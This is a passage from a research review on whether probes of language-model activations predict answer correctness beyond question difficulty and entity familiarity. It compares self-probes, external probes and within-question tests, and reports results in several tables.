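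Another experiment compared two names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the more common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation at the more common name into the prompt with the rarer name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the known-entity feature made no difference. The activation at the name clearly matters for recall, but this may be because it contains facts about the game rather than a separate estimate of how familiar the game is.

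### From a known name to a known fact

A model's familiarity with a name can reasonably be treated as evidence of knowledge, but at best as partial evidence. Familiarity differs between models trained on different text, it predicts success, and changing related activations can change whether a model answers. A probe that detects familiarity has therefore found more than the difficulty of a topic, or of a question for models in general. But a correctness probe has to predict whether the model knows a particular fact. A model that recognises Obama as a politician knows something about him, but it may not know his mother's date of birth.

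For many entities, a model recognizes the name but knows only some of the facts. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on several facts about each of 3,669 entities. The model knew some of the facts but not others for 1,865 of them. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities that fell between their two categories, which makes familiarity look like a better guide to knowledge than it is.

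Tamoyan and colleagues trained their probe on individual facts instead of entities. They gave it the activations at the end of an incomplete sentence such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and it had an AUROC of about 0.90 for both the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. This is some evidence of a signal about the particular fact, but the way they labeled facts made the test easier. They counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, so a model could meet this standard and still answer wrongly. They also dropped the cases in between. The kind of fact might predict the label here too.

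The probe's accuracy also fell from 82% to 65% when the researchers put other facts about the same entity before the sentence, but only to 75% when the added facts were about different entities. Perhaps the extra mentions of the name changed a familiarity signal that the probe relied on.

Small models can recognise names they know very little about. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters who various athletes were. Probes separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones almost perfectly at every size (0.99 to 1.00). The table shows how many of the famous athletes each model described correctly in all five sampled answers.

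| Model size | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The lenient marking is probably fairer, because the strict marking also counted some answers as wrong for being cut off at 64 tokens. In many of the real errors, the model identified the person correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A familiarity probe would give these answers a high score. But telling famous athletes from invented ones is easy, and a finer measure of familiarity might well improve with model size.

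A model's wrong answer can also be a well-known name. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on it. Depending on the question set, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. About 20% to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer did. For example, a model may name a film's producer as its director because the producer's name often appears alongside the title.

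The pattern varies by subject. For players' birthplaces, ChatGPT's wrong answers had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the correct answers to the same questions. For film directors, the median was 5 for the wrong answers and 21 for the correct ones, so ChatGPT typically erred by giving a less popular name.

The models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when it often appears alongside the entity in the question. This held for films and songs in all six models (partial rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.66), but not for birthplaces. Counting these joint appearances still helps detect errors, because correct answers usually appear with the entity even more often. Combining the count with the model's confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. Ni and colleagues note that these correlations do not establish that popularity causes overconfidence.

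Two other results count against a simple rule that fame produces confident errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists erred less often when the wrong one was more famous. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined errors that stay the same across repeated samples, which makes them hard to detect. On PopQA, the popularity of a question's subject predicted which errors were consistent with an AUROC of only 0.41, so these errors were, if anything, more common for less popular subjects. This fits poorly with the higher rate of associated errors among famous people in Cheang and colleagues' data, although an error can be consistent without coming from an association with the name.

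Evidence is mixed on whether models have an internal signal of error that goes beyond familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals and found a feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one shared by wrong answers, but the strongest candidates reflected the topic, the phrasing or the format of the answer. Refusals did share a feature. Kazei tested the chat version of the model with a dictionary from the base version, so the dictionary may have lacked a relevant feature.

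Ferrando and colleagues' score of 0.73 comes from comparing answers about different entities, so their feature could partly reflect how well the model knows each name. A more direct test would be to ask the model several questions about each person and check whether the feature is more active for the facts the model gets wrong. Familiarity with the name alone could not explain such a difference, but the test would also need to control for the kind of fact.

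## Reading a different model's activations

Seo and colleagues' sentence encoder was a weak baseline for a probe on LLaMA, because LLaMA is hundreds of times larger and probably extracts more information from a question. A second language model of similar size to LLaMA is a fairer baseline. If a probe on model B's activations predicts model A's successes as well as a probe on A's own activations does, the probe on A need not be using any information specific to A.

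### Self-probes and external probes

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and math problems from MATH and GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school-level word problems.

For each target model, the researchers trained logistic regressions to predict whether its answer would be right, using activations at the last token of the question. A self-probe uses the target's own activations, while an external probe uses another model's activations on the same question but is still trained to predict whether the target answers correctly. The researchers also trained external probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns text into vectors and does not generate answers.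 They probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over those layers.

Like Seo and colleagues, they separate information about the question, which they call public, from information about the model, which they call private. If self-probes beat every external probe, that would be evidence of private information.

On the full test sets, external probes matched self-probes on factual questions for Llama and Qwen, and on mathematics for all three models. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also particularly good for predicting the other models' successes, so its lead may come from a better representation of the question. Self-probes had a small advantage over the embedding model on factual questions and none in mathematics.

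### How agreement can hide a private signal

Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An external probe can exploit this by predicting whether its own source model will succeed. Suppose models A and B answer ten questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 4 | 1 |
| A wrong | 1 | 4 |

A probe that reads only whether B will be right predicts A's successes with an AUROC of 0.80, though it has no information specific to A. This score leaves a self-probe little room to do better, so comparing the two could miss a private signal in A's activations.

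Two accurate models will often succeed and fail on the same questions even if their errors are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. But models' errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If more accurate models also tend to fail on the same questions, external probes may become harder to beat as models improve.

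To remove the effect of agreement, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. These disagreement subsets contain 805 to 2,320 questions for each pair of models on Mintaka and TriviaQA, but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K.

The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions and filtered for disagreement only when testing. Within a disagreement subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe trained there could predict perfectly whether A is right by reading B's success signal and reversing it.

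### A small advantage on factual questions

On the disagreements, self-probes beat external probes in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks gave the same result as linear probes. Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

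(self − external) / (1 − external)

If the external probe scores 0.50, closing 5% of the distance means scoring 0.525.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as an additional source, and the next table gives the results. Here too, dividing each gap by its published percentage recovers the scores to within about 0.03.

| Target | Questions | Self-advantage, all questions | Self-advantage, disagreements | External probe, disagreements | Self-probe, disagreements |
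|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mintaka | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HotpotQA | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mintaka | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | −0.012 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mintaka | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
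| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | −0.007 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All nine advantages remain positive, and seven remain significant. But the self-probes score only 0.50 to 0.57, so on questions where the models disagree, a probe on a model's own activations barely predicts which ones that model will get right. Averaging over layers hides some of the signal. With the best layer for each probe, the advantages range from 0.030 to 0.081, and the self-probes score about 0.53 to 0.59.

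The advantage is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grows from there. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with fact retrieval, which earlier research places in the middle layers.

Much of the signal the probes use still comes from the names in the question. In a separate test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B], and [Concept C]", and trained probes on the target's activations for that text. These probes' lead over chance was 54% as large as the original probes' on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. This is consistent with the original probes relying heavily on how familiar the model is with an entity.

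### Whether the external probe is handicapped

Because the probes are not retrained on the disagreements, a self-probe can beat the external probe there without reading anything private to A. In the ten-question example, the external probe learned from the full set that A tends to succeed when B does. That rule is always wrong on the two disagreements, so the probe's AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0. A self-probe that read only question difficulty might score 0.5 on them.

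Whether difficulty really is useless on the disagreements depends on the two models. If their successes on a question are independent, given its difficulty, the odds that the target is the one that got it right are

(target's odds of success) / (source's odds of success)

Suppose the target answers 90% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones correctly, while the source answers 80% and 20% correctly. The target's odds of being correct are 2.25 times the source's at both difficulty levels, so the target is right in 69% of the disagreements at each level, and difficulty can't help a probe. If the target instead answered 50% of the hard questions correctly, it would be right in 80% of the hard disagreements. A probe that gave hard questions low scores would then do worse than chance, even if it read the target's own activations.

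So a self-advantage on disagreements could come from private information in the target's activations, which helps the self-probe, or from private information in the source's activations, which makes the external probe less accurate. Either would show that some model's activations contain information about its own success, but not that every model's do. If only model A had such a signal, a probe on A's activations would predict A's success better than a probe on model B's would. A probe on B's activations would also predict B's success better than a probe on A's would, because A's signal would make the probe on A less accurate about B.

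The recovered scores suggest that the handicap is modest, since the best external probes are near chance and not far below it. The scores don't rule out a handicap, because a probe could combine useful public information with a misleading private signal and score near 0.5. The growth with depth doesn't settle whether there is one either, because a signal of the source's own success would presumably develop in the same layers.

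In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are unusually hard questions and that this shift in the data happens to favour self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes "degrade substantially" and self-probes keep an advantage. But the handicap would produce the same pattern, so the reply doesn't address it. The reply also overstates the contrast. By the same calculation, the self-probes scored about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets, so both kinds lost roughly 0.2 on the disagreements, and the external probes lost only 0.004 to 0.032 more than the self-probes.

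The embedding model could provide a cleaner test, because it answers no questions and so has no signal of its own success to mislead a probe. If self-probes also beat a probe of its vectors on these same questions, such a misleading signal could not explain their advantage.

Another solution is to drop the external probe and compare each model's own score. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that write the coordinates of a box around an object described in words. A linear map predicts the box from the activations just before the model writes it, and a large mismatch with the written box is a sign of error. When one model boxed the right object and another boxed a different one, the model that erred had the larger mismatch in 60.8% of cases. Shared difficulty alone would give 50%. This supports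 a model-specific signal, although the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and a model that errs often and has large mismatches on every image could also raise the figure. The mismatch also depends on the written answer, which is not available to a probe on the question.

### Why mathematics differs

Ashuach and colleagues found no self-advantage in mathematics, even on the disagreements. On MATH, the difference between self-probes and external probes stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K external probes did better at most depths. They conclude that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any capable model can represent, while factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored.

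The scores on MATH fit this. The published gaps imply that Gemma's self-probe scored about 0.66 on the disagreements and Llama's about 0.38, each close to the best external probe. A misleading signal from another model can't explain Llama's below-chance score, because the self-probe reads Llama's own activations. The probe may well be reading shared difficulty, which would put it below chance if Llama is right more often on the hard disagreements than on the easy ones.

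But the probes read the activations before the model starts its answer, and the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning on mathematical problems, compared with 32 tokens on factual questions. By the end of a question about a birthplace, the activations may already reflect whether the model knows the answer, but an arithmetic mistake would happen later, during the reasoning. The result is therefore evidence against a private signal before the reasoning starts, but it doesn't show whether one appears later.

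### One predictor for many models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using a different method. They fine-tuned whole language models to predict correctness and read the prediction from the probability of the word "yes". In one experiment, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict its own correct answers and the other's on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

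| Model being predicted | What the predictor sees | Qwen2.5-72B as predictor | Llama3-70B as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's successes slightly better than Llama did when given only the question, and much better when also given the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. Across five families of models, they found no consistent advantage when a model predicted its own successes.

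Averaging each model's lead over the other in predicting its own successes cancels out the difference in their overall strength as predictors, which could otherwise hide a small self-advantage. With the question alone, Qwen leads by 0.031 and Llama trails by 0.006, for an average self-advantage of 0.0125. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. With about 3,500 test questions, differences of this size could be chance, though they are compatible with a small private signal. When the predictors also see the answer, the average becomes negative (−0.017 for the large pair and −0.014 for one of the smaller pairs). One plausible reason is that a model that has just given a wrong answer is less able than another model to detect the mistake.

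Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It beat predictors trained for one model each by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. On Phi-3-mini, which was absent from its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. The comparison somewhat favours the general predictor, because it learned from eight models' records while each specific predictor learned from one model's. But in a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model being predicted lowered the AUROC by 0.005, from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learned evidently applied to any model.

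These findings conflict less with those of Ashuach and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues scored their predictors on whole test sets, where Ashuach and colleagues also found almost no self-advantage. In the ten-question example, A's right and wrong answers form 25 pairs, and only one of them consists of two disagreements. An advantage of 0.03 on such pairs would add about 0.001 to the full AUROC. General predictors can match specific ones because shared difficulty and knowledge of the right answers account for most of the score. A private signal about factual recall could still exist, but it would be small, and the handicap makes its size uncertain.

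Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is similarly divided. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer.

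### When the other model can read the answer

External probes become more useful when they read a finished answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained detectors on five models, each with a small set of added weights, to flag invented names, dates and citations. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text. *Grounding Probes* uses only the activations of a separate observer model, which reads the answer but does not generate it. Its probes detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, but the paper does not compare them with probes on the generating model.

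A good score here shows that one model can check another's text, perhaps against its own knowledge or the supplied documents, but it provides little evidence of what the first model knew when it wrote the text. That may be an advantage for catching errors, because a probe on the model's own activations can reproduce the model's mistaken opinion. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined four models' own answers that they had confidently misjudged. Lu computed a direction from the difference between correct and incorrect answers in one domain, either mathematics or films, and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected.

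## Comparing answers to the same question

Right and wrong attempts at one question share its subject, names, format and difficulty, so a probe with a within-question AUROC above chance must be using information about the attempts themselves. This test doesn't require a second model's activations, unlike the comparison between self-probes and external probes.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still do poorly at ranking answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from nine models and had each model rate its own answers as 0 or 1. After rescaling, these ratings were the best calibrated of the four confidence scores in the study, but they ranked the right answer higher in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability the model gave the rating "1" was less well calibrated but ranked the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

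### Predicting success from other attempts

Bulut measured how well a predictor can do without using the reasoning or even the question. The data were 192,315 public answers to 91,573 mathematical problems, all generated by DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each answer's score was the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, only one other attempt existed, so the score was 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong.

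This score had a pooled AUROC of 0.873. If every problem had exactly two attempts, that would mean one attempt is right about 75 percentage points more often when the other is right than when the other is wrong. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917. Bulut gives a range of 0.79 to 0.95 for the published scores of probes on a model's reasoning.

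Within a problem, the score gives every wrong attempt a higher score than every right one. If three of four attempts are right, each right attempt has two successes among the other three and scores 0.67, while the wrong attempt has three and scores 1. The within-question AUROC is exactly 0, even though the pooled AUROC is 0.873.

The result shows that difficulty alone could produce the published scores, but not that it did, because a probe isn't given the results of other attempts. To check whether it did, Bulut rebuilt one of the published experiments with many attempts per problem.

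### A probe on the first tokens of reasoning

Joey David (2025) reported the original experiment in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. Qwen3-8B answered each of 1,500 MATH problems once, half of them easy and half hard. A linear probe on the activations of the first four reasoning tokens predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the answer would be right. David attributed this to "internal self-assessment of success".

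The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but each half still mixes topics and levels. The two baselines, the length of the text so far and the entropy of the next-token predictions, together reached at most 0.59, but neither measures how hard the problem is.

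The length limit may have mattered too. Of the 1,500 answers, 566 were still unfinished at the 512-token limit. About 620 answers were wrong, so many of these were probably unfinished. The length a solution needs depends largely on the problem.

Bulut used a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because another researcher had already published 256 of its answers to each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran these answers through a compressed copy of the model and trained the same kind of probe on the activations. The pooled AUROC covers eight answers per problem. The within-problem AUROC covers all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. Its average gives more weight to problems with more failures.

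| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC | Within-problem AUROC, problem-centred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

After four tokens, the pooled score matches David's 0.84, but the within-problem score is at chance (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It is also indistinguishable from chance at the nine later positions Bulut tested. This is strong evidence that the 0.849 comes from differences between problems.

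However, a score near 0.5 after four tokens was almost inevitable. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it has processed, so two attempts that start with the same four tokens have identical activations at that point, and the probe scores them equally. Later positions are a fairer test because the attempts have diverged by then.

The reconstruction also stops resembling the original after the first few tokens. David's probe stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens, whereas Bulut's had fallen to 0.586 by the sixteenth. Bulut describes the early signal as a "prompt echo" that fades as the model writes, which fits Bulut's data but not David's. David's probe may have kept predicting which answers would hit the 512-token limit, an effect Bulut's data could not reproduce because its limit was 32,000 tokens. The two models may also behave differently.

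### A signal in a few problems

A probe trained on pooled data mostly learns to distinguish easy problems from hard ones, so it might miss a weaker signal within each problem. Bulut checked for such a signal in two ways after seeing the main results.

The first check subtracted from each activation the average activation for its problem, which removes everything that all attempts at the problem have in common. Bulut trained a probe on these centred activations for some problems and tested it on others. Its scores are in the last column of the table, and the highest is 0.556, at 32 tokens. With shuffled labels, the same procedure gave averages between 0.47 and 0.54, so this is the only score in the column clearly outside that range.

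The second check was a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, trained on some of the attempts and tested on the rest. It can find a signal that is peculiar to one problem. After four tokens, three problems had high scores:

| Problem | AUROC after 4 tokens | Failures among 256 answers | Median length of failures (characters) | Median length of successes (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 18 | 2,364 | 15,321 |
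| Second | 0.84 | 49 | 1,299 | 5,168 |
| Third | 0.78 | 17 | similar | similar |

In the first two problems, the model occasionally answered wrongly after very little reasoning, and these responses could already be identified from their opening tokens. Bulut interprets the third as a real early difference in content. But when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 problems scored as high as 0.76, so 0.78 could easily be due to chance.

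The three problems contain 84 of the 2,178 failures, so even at these scores they would raise the average by only about 0.013. On problems that the model nearly always failed, the activations did not predict which attempts would fail.

### Adding difficulty to the baseline

When an experiment has only one attempt per question, researchers can instead include the question's difficulty in the baseline and measure what the activations add. Bulut pre-registered such a test, fixing the predictors, outcomes and success criterion before looking at the test results.

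Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems. The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple measures of its text, and which model was answering. The fuller predictor added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average entropy and how far the activations moved from one token to the next. On the test problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.167). For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the AUROC fell by 0.090 (95% interval for the change, −0.213 to 0.033).

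This result is weak evidence against an early signal. The largest possible gain over 0.828 is 0.172, so the interval excludes almost none of the possible improvements. The test contained only 33 attempts, and the baseline was already perfect on Gemma's 16, so only Ministral's 17 could show an improvement. Removing the official difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC to 0.914, another sign that the test is noisy. The fifteen summaries may also miss information that a probe on the full activations would find. Bulut seems right to give this result less weight than the within-problem comparison.

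Kazei added each question's category to the baseline on his own question set, where success rates ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% by category. Adding the activations then improved accuracy at predicting correctness by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. On obscure questions alone, they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The activations helped much more in separating refusals from wrong answers, where they added 7.4 points to a predictor based on the question's words.

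Kirin had more data and tested the same probe with and without difficulty in the baseline. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token instead of once, as a standard model does. Kirin's earlier tests read the activations just before the final-answer line. Kirin checked a sample of 1,557 answers and found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could succeed by recognising a finished answer. The newer tests read only the first 48 tokens and exclude answers that state a conclusion within them.

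The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer to a logic puzzle is right. Token confidence means the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The six facts are the length of the prompt, the numbers of proof steps, variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct.

| Puzzles | Baseline | Baseline alone | With activations | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
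| First set (599) | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set | Token confidence and six facts | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Second set | The same, plus activations at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

On the second set, adding the six facts to the baseline cut the gain by about two thirds. Judged by AUROC, difficulty accounts for most of what the probe predicts across questions. But on the scale used earlier for ParaRel, where independent signals add up, the activations' contribution falls only from about 0.44 to 0.34. Kirin does not state what share of the signal is difficulty, which is sensible because the two measures disagree.

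The 0.053 also depends on how the software divides the questions for cross-validation. Across 31 equally valid divisions, the interval excluded zero in 16.

Bulut notes that a probe applied before generation, like the one Lugoloobi and colleagues trained, would be a stronger baseline than the question's text. Kirin's last baseline, in the last row of the table, includes the activations such a probe would use. The first 48 tokens still added 0.049, so they seem to carry information that the model's representation of the question doesn't.

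### Two answers to one logic puzzle

Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle, so the same probe could also be tested on answers to the same puzzle. In the second set, 43 of the held-out puzzles had both a right and a wrong answer that stated nothing within 48 tokens, which gave 73 pairs. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%). For token confidence and the six facts, the figure was 52%. When Kirin rotated the test data so that every puzzle was in the test set once, the probe ranked 71% of 237 pairs correctly.

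The probe has therefore found attempt-level information, but this may only reflect how soon the model will answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one, so simply choosing the answer that concludes later would be right about 78% of the time. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer concluded earlier and in 52% of the others. Nearly all the conclusions came after the 48 tokens the probe read, but the opening of an answer evidently gives some indication of how soon the conclusion will come.

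This resembles two of Bulut's three problems, where the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones. In both studies, the clearest early sign of failure is that the model is about to answer too quickly. That is a property of the attempt and may cause the error, but it isn't an internal judgement that the attempt is going wrong.

The visible words carry the same signal. A word-frequency (TF-IDF) classifier read the same 48 tokens and picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. DeBERTa, an older language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, was right in 72%. Two attempts at one question can have different activations only if their words differ, so it makes sense that text classifiers can do about as well as a probe. A probe might still have an advantage if the model's activations captured the meaning of the words better than the classifier did, but this test showed no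 sign of an advantage.

Kirin trained another probe on the early activations to predict which of the three options (true, false or unknown) an answer would choose. On 155 answers that turned out wrong, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option that the model went on to choose 17% of the time. For two answers to the same puzzle that chose different options, it matched them to their own options in only 54% of cases, which could be chance. The early activations seem to contain information about the correct solution to the puzzle, but hardly any about which solution the attempt will reach.

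The within-question result has not yet been reproduced in other settings. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K (interval 45% to 61%) and 57% of 102 pairs on an earlier version of the Ouro model (46% to 67%). Both intervals include the 50% expected by chance, but also accuracies high enough to be useful.

### Ranking finished answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether activations can be used to rank complete answers to the same question. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these kinds because each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and a larger language model graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the model never produced the dataset's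 reference answer, so the researchers added it to the list of answers. In some of those cases the model had given a correct answer in different words, but for 56% of questions all 1,000 answers were wrong.

They then ranked the answers by four scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked to check the answer, and the output of a linear probe on the activations after the answer. For each score, they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculated the share in which the correct answer ranked higher. On the Volvo B58 question, generation probability ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, the model's own check ordered five, and the probe ordered all eight.

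The probe did best on average for every combination of model and type of question. Its relative lead over the next-best score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

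Question difficulty cannot produce these results, but superficial differences between the answers might. In the probe's training pairs, the right answers had to match the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, which tends to produce odd wording. A probe could therefore learn to prefer standard names, and the correct answers that the researchers added to the lists were standard names from the dataset.

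Choosing only among answers the model produced avoids the problem with the added answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models when a score is used to pick one answer to each question.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always taking the most likely next token | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of the sampled answers | 22.0% |
| Highest probability of generation | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
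| Highest probe score, with missing reference answers added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

The probe still does best, beating the probability of generation by 1.4 percentage points. This is evidence of a real signal about individual answers, but a much smaller one than a reader might infer from the 40%. Most of the improvement to 32.0% depends on answers that the researchers supplied.

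The evidence from finished answers is weaker for long reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the last token of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to MATH problems. Its AUROC was 0.953 on 200 new problems with one solution each. They then sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which was possible for only 18 problems. The average scores of right and wrong solutions differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. The same conversion gives 0.54 to 0.69 across the four models in this test.

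The probe also helped little in choosing a solution. With 12 solutions per problem, the one it ranked highest was right 62% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. Most of the probe's 0.953 score probably reflects which problems are hard, though Yuan and colleagues present the probe as evidence that models detect their own errors.

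### Why forecasting is harder than checking

A probe that reads a finished answer has an easier task than one that reads the start of an attempt. When a model has written only a few tokens, the outcome still depends partly on random choices among the tokens to come, so any predictor can at best estimate the chance of success from that point.

Suppose that after 48 tokens, half the attempts at a question have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. A probe that estimated these chances perfectly would have a within-question AUROC of only 0.60. Once the answers are complete, each is either right or wrong, and a perfect probe could reach 1. A low early score may therefore mean that the outcome is still open rather than that the probe missed something.

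Bulut provides some direct evidence that a partly finished attempt can still succeed or fail. The experiment cut attempts off at various points and sampled new continuations from each point. At 148 of these points, one to three of the first four continuations succeeded. After four more continuations from each, 55 of the 148 points still had three to five successes out of eight.

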